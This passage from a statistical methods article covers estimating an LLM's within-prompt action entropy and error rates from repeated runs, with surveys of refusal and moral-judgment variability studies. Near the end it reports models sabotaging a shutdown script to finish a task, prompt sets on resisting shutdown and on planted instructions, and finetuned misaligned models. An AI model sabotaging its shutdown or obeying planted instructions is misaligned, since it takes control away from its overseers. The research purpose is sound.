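Social scientists call the general problem residual confounding. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The partial correlation between sales and deaths was −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature. It rose to 0.33 when they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that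 true differences in temperature accounted for 40% of the variance in the ratings. With the ratings, a spurious partial correlation appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations.

An estimated action rate is an imperfect measure, like the heat rating. In the four-prompt example, the frequencies from ten runs have a reliability of 0.115/(0.115 + 0.0125) = 0.90, well above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally accept. But the false positive rate rises with the sample size, so extra test runs make the mistake more likely. With 30,000 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of only 0.2, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 25% for a test that should have 5%. In the honesty example, even 100 reference runs per prompt leave a gap of about 0.005 nats per test run. Over 10,000 test runs, this could add up to 50 nats of log-likelihood, and a standard test for one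 extra variable requires only about 1.9.

### Counting a run in its own rate

If researchers use the same ten runs per prompt both to estimate the action rate and to score that estimate, each run contributes a tenth of its own forecast. The expected Brier score of the frequencies on their own runs is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/K), which is 0.1125 in the example. That is better than the ceiling of 0.125, which no genuine prompt-only forecast can beat. A predictor that used the reasoning to reach a true score of 0.115 would therefore appear worse than these frequencies, despite beating the ceiling. This leak can hide a real contribution from the reasoning, whereas the shortfall from a finite K can make the reasoning appear to contribute when it does not.

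Machine learning practitioners often replace a category, such as a user's identity, with the average outcome for that category. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which every training case has its own category and the outcomes are coin tosses. The averages then predict the training cases perfectly but new cases no better than chance. Estimating each prompt's action rate from a single run would have the same effect.

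Leakage usually does less damage on ordinary tabular data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) computed category averages with the test rows included and found that this raised the AUC by 0.021 on average across 1,208 datasets. The size of the increase depends on how many cases share a category, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) varies that number to control the strength of the leak in its experiments. A prompt with ten runs is a small category, so the leak should be stronger there.

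### Leaving the run out

Estimating each run's rate from the other K − 1 runs still leaks the answer. If k runs on the prompt ended in yes, the leave-one-out rate is (k − 1)/(K − 1) for a run that ended in yes and k/(K − 1) for a run that ended in no. With 5 yes answers in 10 runs, the runs that ended in yes get 4/9 and the runs that ended in no get 5/9. A model given the prompt and this rate can infer the answer, because a rate below one half means yes for this prompt.

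Prokhorenkova and colleagues prove the same for a category that all cases share, where a single threshold classifies the training data perfectly. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed on random labels that the leak can raise or lower a predictor's score, depending on how the predictor uses the average label among the remaining cases. A dummy predictor that returned the negative of that average had an AUC of 1, when it should have had 0.5. Ordinary models tend to predict values close to the average of their training data, which is always slightly lower when the omitted case is a yes, so logistic regression had an average AUC of only 0.23.

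Leave-one-out rates are safe to use as prediction targets. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran each prompt ten times and labelled each run with the share of the other valid runs that gave the same answer. They then trained a model to predict this share from the run's reasoning and answer. This is sound because the share is a fair estimate of how often a fresh run would repeat the answer. But a leave-one-out rate leaks the answer when it is an input to a fitted model that predicts the run's own action.

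Codes make this worse because they can identify the prompt. A second prompt with 4 yes answers in 10 runs has leave-one-out rates of 3/9 for its yes runs and 4/9 for its no runs. The five yes runs from the first prompt and the six no runs from the second then share the rate 4/9, so the rate alone cannot separate them. A code that appears in every trace on the first prompt and in none on the second separates them perfectly, and a regression would credit the code with predicting the action.

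Leaving out more runs at a time weakens the leak but doesn't remove it. When Austin and colleagues left out 100 cases from sets of 250 to 300, the dummy predictor still had an average AUC of 0.55. They recommend dropping one extra case with the opposite outcome each time, so that the remaining average never changes. If 5 of 10 answers are yes, that average is 4/8 for every run. This works for scoring a model on a single dataset, as they do, but it works poorly here. The shared value depends on all ten outcomes, including the one to be predicted, so the first leak comes back over many prompts. And a prompt whose ten runs all agree has no opposite case to drop.

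### Separate reference and test runs

Both leaks disappear if the researcher estimates the rates from one set of runs, the reference runs, and scores them on a separate set of test runs. A test run then contributes nothing to its own forecast, which removes the first leak. All test runs on a prompt get the same forecast, so it is no higher for the runs that ended in yes, which removes the second. If 5 of a prompt's 10 reference runs ended in yes, the forecast for each of its test runs is 0.5. This baseline predicts from the prompt alone, so its expected score cannot exceed the ceiling.

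The split has to divide the runs on each prompt, so that every prompt appears on both sides. Splitting by item instead measures how well a predictor extrapolates to items it has not seen, as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an updated version of the paper on tables of human behaviour mentioned earlier. They also warn that a table approximates the best achievable score only when there are many observations per row. Their own tables had about 180 observations for each lottery and 48 for each game.

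Prokhorenkova and colleagues object that a separate set wastes data, and prefer to put the cases in random order and compute each average from earlier cases only. This also avoids both leaks, but the rates for the first few runs on each prompt are very noisy. The method works well for an old dataset with few runs per prompt, but a researcher who can still sample the model is better off collecting more runs. Researchers can also save data by swapping the two sets and repeating the analysis, as long as they fit and score each direction separately. Pooling the two directions would reintroduce a weak form of the leave-out leak.

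### Dividing a fixed budget

With N prompts, and K reference runs and M test runs per prompt, the total number of runs is B = N(K + M). It is best to choose K first, because more test data can't correct a poor baseline. The researcher decides on the smallest reduction in log loss worth detecting, then chooses K so that the baseline's shortfall, 1/(2K), is a small fraction of it. For a reduction of 0.02 nats, K = 100 gives a shortfall of 0.005 nats, a quarter of the reduction.

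M comes next. On each test run, the gain from a code is the baseline's log loss minus the log loss of the predictor that also uses the code. Let S² be the variance of the average gain between prompts, and W the variance of the gain between runs on one prompt. The estimated mean gain then has a variance of

(S² + W/M)/N = (K + M)(S² + W/M)/B

which is smallest at M = √(KW/S²). A small pilot can estimate W and S². Failing that, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* offers a rough guide. In comparisons between models on a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to repeated sampling, which would put W/S² above 4. The gain from a code may behave differently. Taking 4 as a starting value, K = 100 leads to M = 20, and a budget of 12,000 runs covers 100 prompts.

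Spreading the same budget over 1,000 prompts, with 10 reference runs and 2 test runs on each, would halve the standard error but raise the shortfall from 0.005 to 0.05 nats, more than twice the effect the study was meant to detect. Other work also finds that repeated sampling of each item can be worthwhile. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible than collecting fewer on more items. For models that grade other models' work, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a compromise between using more items, which reduces the variance from differences between items, and using more repeats, which reduces the part of the noise that falls with the square of the number of repeats.

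After collecting the runs, the researcher assigns them to the two sets at random, so that a busy server or an unannounced update affects both alike. The researcher then uses the reference runs to set m and κ. As a further check, which needs no new runs, the researcher repeats the analysis with only 25 and then 50 of the 100 reference runs on each prompt. If a code merely identifies prompts, its apparent gain will shrink towards zero as the number of reference runs increases, but if it carries information about the run, the gain will level off above zero.

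## Estimating the entropy that remains within prompts

No prompt-only predictor can have an expected log loss below the within-prompt entropy, H(A|X), which is the uncertainty left for the reasoning to explain. The obvious way to estimate this entropy is to compute the entropy of the observed action frequencies on each prompt and average over prompts, but this "plug-in estimate" is too low on average.

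The plug-in estimate is too low on average because chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true rates, and uneven frequencies have less entropy. For example, the true entropy of a fair coin toss is 0.693 nats. If we toss the coin three times, all three tosses agree a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 0.637. The average estimate is 0.477 nats, which is 31% too low. With only one run per prompt, the estimate is always 0.

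### The size of the bias

Let f(a) be the frequency of action a in K runs on one prompt and p(a) its true rate. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the bias by splitting the plug-in entropy into two parts:

H(f) = −Σ f(a) ln p(a) − D(f‖p)

The first part averages to the true entropy H(p), because each frequency averages to its true rate. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(f‖p), which is never negative. The plug-in estimate is therefore too low on average by E[D(f‖p)], whatever the true rates are.

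For small errors,

D(f‖p) ≈ Σ (f(a) − p(a))²/(2p(a))

The squared error in the numerator averages p(a)(1 − p(a))/K, so each action contributes (1 − p(a))/(2K). The rates sum to 1, so the total over m possible actions is (m − 1)/(2K), and

E[H(f)] − H(p) ≈ −(m − 1)/(2K)

For two actions and ten runs, this is −0.05 nats. The exact figures for prompts 2, 3 and 4 are between −0.053 and −0.059, and prompt 1, where the model never says yes, has no bias. The average plug-in estimate over the four prompts is 0.337 nats, compared with a true value of 0.380.

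Underestimating H(A|X) makes the prompt look more informative than it is. With thousands of runs, the estimate of H(A) has almost no bias, so subtracting the plug-in estimate of H(A|X) gives about 0.673 − 0.337 = 0.336 nats of mutual information, when the true value is 0.293. Arora and colleagues found a larger error of this kind when they repeated a study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is related to the adjectives that modify them. For Spanish, the plug-in method gave a mutual information of 20.5% of its maximum, while a better estimator gave 10.5%.

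### The Miller–Madow correction

The simplest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (m − 1)/(2K) to the plug-in estimate and requires a value for m. Using m = 2 for every yes-or-no prompt raises the average estimate in the example to 0.387 nats, which is slightly too high because it wrongly adds 0.05 nats to the estimate for prompt 1. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) instead sets m to the number of different outcomes that appear in the sample. A prompt with ten identical runs then gets no correction, and the average estimate is 0.369 nats. Both averages are much closer to 0.380 than the uncorrected one.

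With very few runs the correction is large. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty about its answer at each step of its reasoning from five completions. The correction there is 0.1 nats when the completions contain two different answers and 0.4 nats when all five differ. It cancels only when comparing two steps with the same number of different answers. This affects *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026), which uses uncorrected plug-in entropies from 16 continuations to follow how uncertainty changes along a trace. If five answers are possible early on and two later, the bias shrinks from about 0.125 to 0.031 nats, so the measured fall in entropy is about 0.09 nats too small. The paper repeats part of the analysis with 32 continuations and finds similar results.

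The Miller–Madow correction works only when K is much larger than m. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies it to information estimates for neural networks, including cases with too little data for the number of possible states. Some of the corrected values are impossible, falling as low as −3.2 bits. Higher-order corrections exist, but they depend on the unknown rates.

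### Other estimators for small K

Grassberger, in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, replaces the logarithm in the plug-in formula with a function G, defined only for whole numbers, whose errors nearly cancel on average. If action a occurs k(a) times, the estimate is

Ĥ = ψ(K) − (1/K) Σ k(a) G(k(a))

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, tested this version on 100 million sets of three fair coin tosses. The average estimate was 0.99995 bits, against a true value of 1 bit and a plug-in average of 0.689.

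The individual estimates are much less accurate than their average. The formula gives 0.193 nats when the three tosses agree and 0.860 nats when they split, which is more than the maximum for a two-outcome variable. For ten identical runs, it gives −0.052 nats. Such errors cancel over many runs at moderate rates, but not on prompt 1, where every set of ten runs is identical. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (Bonachela, Hinrichsen and Muñoz, 2008) found that for 20 samples of a two-outcome variable, Grassberger's estimator, which was designed for many outcomes that are each improbable, had a larger mean squared error than the plug-in estimator.

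Bonachela and colleagues proposed an alternative that amounts to a Bayesian estimate. It treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand and averages the entropy over the rates that remain plausible after the runs. This reduces the squared error over a wide range of rates, but the estimate is too high when the rate is near 0. It is 0.252 nats after ten identical runs and still 0.051 after 100. This makes it a poor choice for refusals or tool calls, where the model may act consistently on most prompts. A researcher can instead use the beta distribution fitted to the prompts in the previous section, which gives 0.135 nats for ten runs that all end in no.

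The choice of prior matters far more when there are many possible actions. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that priors that seem neutral about the rates can strongly favor a narrow range of entropies. With two actions, the uniform prior implies a mean entropy of 0.50 nats with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the data can easily change the estimate. With 1,000 actions, it implies a mean of 6.49 nats with a standard deviation of 0.017, and the estimate hardly changes until the sample is large. Nemenman and colleagues therefore mixed many priors so that all entropies were about equally likely in advance. On three test distributions with 1,000 categories, their estimator was within about 10% of the true entropy after as few as 30 samples.

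Researchers who group free-text answers by meaning often face this problem, since they may not know how many groups exist. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.79 for the plug-in estimate and 1.10 for a method that uses the number of groups seen exactly once to allow for unseen groups. The error fell to 0.69 when they also used the similarity between answers to estimate the number of groups. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, tested another such method on 72 artificial distributions with ten samples each, and it had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples.

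These methods suit open-ended answers but not a fixed yes-or-no choice. If nine runs end in yes and one in no, a method that counts single occurrences gives a 10% chance that the next run will end in a third action, even though only two are possible. For two actions and 100 runs, the plug-in bias is only about 0.005 nats, so the Miller–Madow correction is enough.

No estimator can make up for having only one run per prompt. Grassberger considered a two-valued outcome and a variable X with thousands of values, most of which appear only once in the data. The outcomes look like a random string whether or not X determines them. Bayesian methods still gave substantial estimates of mutual information, which Grassberger attributes to priors that the data did not justify. Similarly, we cannot tell from 5,000 prompts with one run each whether a model is perfectly consistent or decides by tossing a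 coin.

### A bound on each side

The held-out log loss, measured on test runs with rates estimated from separate reference runs, errs in the other direction. Its expected excess over H(A|X) is E[D(p‖q)], where q is the estimated rate, and the previous section put this at about (m − 1)/(2K). The plug-in shortfall is E[D(f‖p)]. The two divergences take their arguments in opposite order, but for small errors they are nearly equal, so the truth should lie about halfway between the two estimates. With ten reference runs and add-half smoothing, the expected values are:

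| Prompt | True entropy | Plug-in | Held-out log loss | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.545 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.741 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.358 | 0.312 |
| Average | 0.380 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.380 |

The midpoint is too high on prompt 1 and too low on the other three, and these errors partly cancel in the average. If the model were fully consistent on most prompts, the plug-in estimate would be almost right and the midpoint would be too high. The two figures are still lower and upper bounds in expectation at every rate, but the true entropy may not be midway between them when the rate is near 0 or 1.

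Both bounds depend on how the researcher collects the data. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of how well spelling predicts pronunciation, uses the same upper bound but warns that its plug-in estimate is not a reliable lower bound, because it samples words and pools their counts into a ratio, which could be biased upward or downward. The lower bound is reliable when the researcher fixes the number of independent runs on each prompt and weights all prompts equally.

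### An exact correction for variance

The average variance within a prompt, p(1 − p), is easier to estimate. The plug-in value f(1 − f) has an expected value of p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K, so multiplying it by K/(K − 1) removes the bias for any rate and any K of at least 2. In the example, this correction raises the average for ten runs per prompt from 0.1125 to the true value of 0.125.

The correction is exact because two runs on the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the share of disagreeing pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate of the variance, and it equals f(1 − f)K/(K − 1). Entropy has no unbiased estimate because, as Bonachela and colleagues explain, the expected value of anything computed from K yes-or-no runs is a polynomial in p, and entropy is not a polynomial. A researcher with only five or ten runs per prompt may therefore do better to report the variance with the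 entropy or instead of it.

### The minimum error rate

The researcher must also estimate the best possible accuracy. The lowest error rate any prompt-only predictor can reach is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0.20 in the example. Ishida and colleagues proved that replacing p with a noisy observed frequency f generally biases the result. On prompt 3, where the true rate is 0.5, the smaller of f and 1 − f cannot exceed 0.5 and is usually below it. With ten runs it averages 0.377. On prompt 2 it averages 0.1985, almost exactly the true 0.2, because ten runs rarely put the frequency on the wrong side of one half. The average over all four prompts is 0.169, so the researcher would believe that 83% accuracy was possible when the ceiling is 80%.

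Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, gave bounds that reflect this difference between prompts. They study items that several people have labelled, and their m, the number of labels per item, corresponds to K here. The estimate is never too high on average, and the amount by which it is too low is at most the average over items of the smaller of these two quantities:

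p(1 − p)/(|1 − 2p|K) and √(π/(2K))

The first shrinks as 1/K and applies when the rate is well away from one half. The second shrinks only as 1/√K and applies near one half, where the first becomes infinite. On prompt 3, going from 10 to 100 runs reduces the actual bias to about a third, from 0.123 to 0.040.

Their main example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the ten categories reduced to animals and everything else. The test set has 10,000 images with about 50 human labels each. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because the minimum error rate for two categories cannot exceed 0.5. Ushio and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.00276 by using the fact that an existing image classifier had an error rate of only 0.0005, so most images must have rates close to 0 or 1. But 0.00276 is still more than five times that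 classifier's error rate, so the bound is too loose to establish whether the classifier is close to optimal.

Separate test runs provide an upper bound here too. The researcher picks the more common action in the reference runs and counts how often the test runs differ from it. With ten reference runs and ties broken at random, the expected error in the example is 0.203, much closer to the true 0.200 than the plug-in estimate of 0.169. The two actions on prompt 3 are equally likely, so either choice gives the same expected error, and on the other prompts the researcher seldom picks the less likely action.

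### When an action never appears

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all 100 runs. The plug-in entropy is 0, and the Miller–Madow correction leaves it at 0 if m is the number of actions observed. But if the model complied 3% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 100 refusals in a row. A 95% upper limit on the compliance rate is therefore close to 3%. A rate of 3% has an entropy of 0.13 nats, which is a third of the average within-prompt entropy in the four-prompt example.

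No correction formula can determine the prompt's entropy, because the runs are consistent with every value from 0 to 0.13 nats. More runs can narrow this range, but lowering the upper limit to 0.01 nats would take about 2,300 runs on that prompt, all producing the same action.

The average entropy over many prompts is easier to bound. If 1,000 prompts are sampled 100 times each and every response is a refusal, the 95% limit on their average compliance rate is 3 in 100,000. For a given average rate, the average entropy is highest when every prompt has that same rate, so the corresponding limit on average entropy is 0.0003 nats. One of the prompts could still have a compliance rate of 3%, and for a dangerous action that prompt may matter more than the average.

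### False entropy from labelling errors

Misclassifying runs raises the entropy estimate. If a judge model mislabels 5% of actions at random, in either direction, a prompt that the model always refuses appears to have an entropy of 0.20 nats instead of 0. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

More generally, with an error rate e, a true rate p appears as

r = p + e(1 − 2p)

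which moves every rate towards one half. In the four-prompt example, a 5% error rate raises the four entropies from 0, 0.500, 0.693 and 0.325 to 0.199, 0.539, 0.693 and 0.405. The average rises from 0.380 to 0.459 nats, an increase of about a fifth. More than 60% of that increase comes from prompt 1, where the model's behaviour never varies. Since small K lowers the plug-in estimate, the two errors can partly cancel, and a plausible figure is no evidence that either is small.

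If the researcher knows e, solving the equation gives p = (r − e)/(1 − 2e). This assumes that the judge makes both kinds of error equally often and is equally reliable on all prompts. The researcher can test these assumptions by checking a sample of runs by hand. Ushio and colleagues faced a similar problem with CIFAR-10. The people who supplied the 50 labels per image saw shrunken photographs, which made them less certain, and the estimated minimum error was higher than the existing classifier's error rate.

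Their solution needs one trustworthy label per item. They sort the items by distorted rate, then fit new rates that never decrease along this order and match the trustworthy labels as closely as possible. Given enough items, this recovers the minimum error rate as long as the distortion kept the items in the right order. Random mislabelling by a judge keeps them in order if e is the same everywhere and below one half, so a researcher could apply the method by checking one run per prompt by hand. With few runs per prompt, chance would also disturb the order and make the result less accurate.

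### Confidence intervals

The researcher can compute a 95% confidence interval for the average entropy with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population. From N prompts, a program draws N at random with replacement and averages their entropies. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues computed their intervals this way, by resampling questions.

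When the program resamples to compute the interval, it has to draw whole prompts, each with all its runs. Ten runs on one prompt give a lot of information about that prompt but little about how entropy differs between prompts, so treating 1,000 runs on 100 prompts as 1,000 independent observations makes the interval too narrow. Resampling the runs within each prompt also lowers the plug-in entropy by roughly another (m − 1)/(2K), because the resampled frequencies scatter around the observed ones just as the observed ones scatter around the true rates. If the set contains several rewordings of one question, the program should draw them as a group.

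The interval reflects chance variation but not bias. With 100 prompts of the four types in equal numbers and ten runs on each, the plug-in estimate has an interval of about 0.337 ± 0.055 nats, which includes the true value of 0.380. With 1,000 prompts, the interval narrows to about ± 0.017 and typically excludes the true value. So a large study with few runs per prompt can report a precise but wrong entropy unless the researcher corrects the estimate before resampling.

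### Finer categories raise the entropy

The entropy also depends on how finely the researcher divides the actions. In the sibling question, the model tells the parents in 77% of runs, and the entropy is 0.539 nats. Suppose the model tells the parents at once in half of those runs and first gives the sibling a chance to confess in the other half. If the researcher counts these as separate actions, the entropy rises by 0.77 × 0.693 = 0.534 nats, to 1.073, so it nearly doubles even though the model's behaviour is the same.

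Splitting a category cannot lower the true entropy, because the new entropy is the old entropy plus the average uncertainty about which subcategory a run falls into. Splitting also increases the bias, because it makes m larger. At the extreme, if a researcher treats every distinct text as its own action, ten runs will usually give ten different actions, and the plug-in estimate will then be ln 10 = 2.30 nats, whatever the true entropy is.

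Researchers also need a rule for outputs that fit no category. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues put answers that their software could not read into a separate category. This adds entropy whenever some runs on a prompt are readable and others are not. If they had discarded the unreadable runs, they would have measured the entropy of the readable answers only. Two entropies are comparable only if the researchers used the same categories and the same rule for outputs that fit none of them.

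## How much models' actions vary when the prompt is repeated

Kortukov and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, using six sets of prompts and four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the sets contain multiple-choice questions about whether the model would take a smaller reward sooner, resist being shut down or seek wealth. The others contain dangerous requests, documents with planted instructions, and posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members judge who is to blame in personal disputes. The share of prompts with mixed results ranged from 23% to 88%, and for the smallest model, from DeepSeek, it was above half in every set.

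The share of mixed prompts is an undercount, and it also doesn't determine the within-prompt entropy. If every prompt in a set had a rate of 5%, about 40% of them would look mixed in ten runs, and the entropy would be 0.20 nats. If 40% of the prompts had a rate of 50% and the model never varied on the rest, about 40% would again look mixed, but the entropy would be 0.28 nats.

Refusals seem to vary less. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The 20 responses to a request received more than one label for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. With five runs at a single temperature, the share of requests with more than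 one label was 5–12% at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1, though five runs miss even more of the variation than ten do.

Most of the variation was on requests where it is unclear what the model should do. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this standard, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were.

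The judge model also contributes to the measured variation. When Larsen changed the judge, the share of mixed requests for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 27%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate the same responses repeatedly. For responses about sex crimes, the noisiest category, a judge's repeated ratings of one response had a variance of 0.033, the same variance as an action taken 3.4% of the time.

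Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured entropy directly. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and asked each of four chat models 15 times per post who was at fault, with five possible verdicts, at temperature 0.4. Converted to nats, the average entropies were 0.07 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.15 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.25 for DeepSeek V3. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so written reasoning could not have caused any of this variation.

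Answers can vary more when the scale is finer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare cases to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition, and asked for ratings on five- or seven-point scales. For the median model, the most common rating made up 63–84% of the answers, depending on the question.

### Variance across questions and across runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares the two kinds of variation on a much larger scale, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks that have correct answers. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two models' scores on every question. Where the models answered each question several times, it splits the variance of that difference into a part from the choice of questions and a part from repeated sampling. The sampling part is usually larger.

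Variation within prompts can make up most of the variance in the difference between two models' scores without making up most of the variance in either model's own scores. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, while the random variation of the two models adds up. On the four example prompts, the first model has rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose a second model has rates of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the first model alone, the variance is 0.115 across prompts and 0.125 within them. For the difference between the models, it is 0.0025 across prompts and 0.125 + 0.135 = 0.260 within them.

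For predicting a single model, a more useful finding in the same paper is that the model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is its average accuracy. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, which is half of the total variance, p(1 − p), so the other half is within questions. At an average accuracy of 50%, the within-prompt entropy would be 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386 nats, or 56% of the total. The four-prompt example has almost the same split.

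The share of variation that comes from sampling depends on the temperature. In comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand short programs, variation across questions was larger at temperature 0.2 and variation across repeated answers to the same question was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. All the data are about whether answers were correct, so the even split between the two kinds of variation may not hold for refusals or moral choices.

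The share of variance that comes from repeating a prompt also depends on what the researcher measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 runs of each. Repeated runs accounted for 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 34% in their number. Much of the rest came from differences between models, which don't matter to someone predicting a known model. Excluding those differences raises the shares to 18% and 69%. All ten versions asked for the same thing, so a more varied set of prompts would probably give lower shares.

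### Ambiguity, indifference and incoherence

None of these measurements explains why a model's answers vary. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, distinguish three reasons.

An ambiguous prompt has several reasonable readings, and different runs may act on different ones. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority.

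A model is indifferent if it has no preference but has to name an option. Models forced to choose which country's citizens to save pick a given country only some of the time. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues call a model incoherent on a question if its answers contradict one another. They wrote 175 short questions, each meant to have only one reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. One asked whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Models answered in their own words and could call a question unclear, and a model that always did so would count as coherent. The researchers asked each question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into mutually incompatible positions.

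The entropy of these positions averaged 0.06 nats for 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models. Depending on the model, 71–94% of questions produced the same position in all 20 runs. This result isn't directly comparable with the high shares of mixed prompts that Kortukov and colleagues found, because Graham and colleagues chose questions that give a model little reason to vary its position and turned reasoning off for most of the models that offer it.

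Finetuning GPT-4.1, which means training it further on specialised examples, raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. When asked to describe itself, the original model took the same position every time, while a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Safety researchers use such models as examples of misaligned AI and usually report how often the models give misaligned answers. That rate doesn't distinguish a model with a stable bad goal from one that takes on a different character in each run. Two of the least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of their variation. Two other versions were trained on politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing ordinary examples into their training data restored normal consistency.

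Graham and colleagues also asked 20 short questions, nearly all of them factual, in three framings each, such as with a promised tip or a threat. They split the entropy into variation explained by the framing and variation remaining within each framing. In the models that varied appreciably, the variation within framings was several times larger. This may not hold for moral choices, since Blandfort and colleagues found in their experiments that short cues changed the rates far more than repetition did.

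For someone who sees only the prompt, the source of the entropy makes no difference. A 77–23 split costs 0.539 nats on average whether the model reads the question in two ways, has no preference or contradicts itself. But the source affects what could reduce the entropy, and what a successful code would mean:

- If the question is ambiguous, a clearer wording should remove much of the entropy. The trace may also show early on which reading the model adopted. A code could then predict the action well just by recording which question the model was answering.
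- If the model is indifferent, weak associations or the last random draw may decide the action, and the trace may contain little that predicts it. Adding a neutral option is a cheap test.
- If the model is incoherent, different runs may argue from incompatible values, and a code for values could pick this up. It would describe the run, though, and not a stable value of the model.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

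In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how variation changes as models reason for longer or grow larger. They split a model's error on each question into bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (the scatter of individual answers around that average). Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

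The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and safety questions, with at least 30 runs on most of them. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within single science questions, the longer half of the runs also had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but similar accuracy. The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy.

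The 30 runs on the science and general-knowledge questions used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from differences between prompts, and a predictor given only the prompt could predict that part.

Graham and colleagues object to how the measure averages answers. In the results for open-weight models of different sizes, each answer is a single letter, which the software represents as a probability of 1 for that letter and 0 for the others. The software replaces each 0 with about 10⁻¹² to avoid infinite logarithms, then takes a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. If eight of nine runs answer A and one answers B, the geometric mean is 0.046 for A and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for B. After rescaling, A has practically all of the probability, so the "average" answer is simply the most common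 one. The measure then counts all of the error as variance if A is correct, because the bias is close to zero, but only an eighth of it if B is correct.

| Runs on one question | Entropy (nats) | Error-incoherence, log loss | Error-incoherence, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 9 correct | 0.349 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 of 9 give the same wrong answer | 0.349 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 999 of 1,000 correct | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

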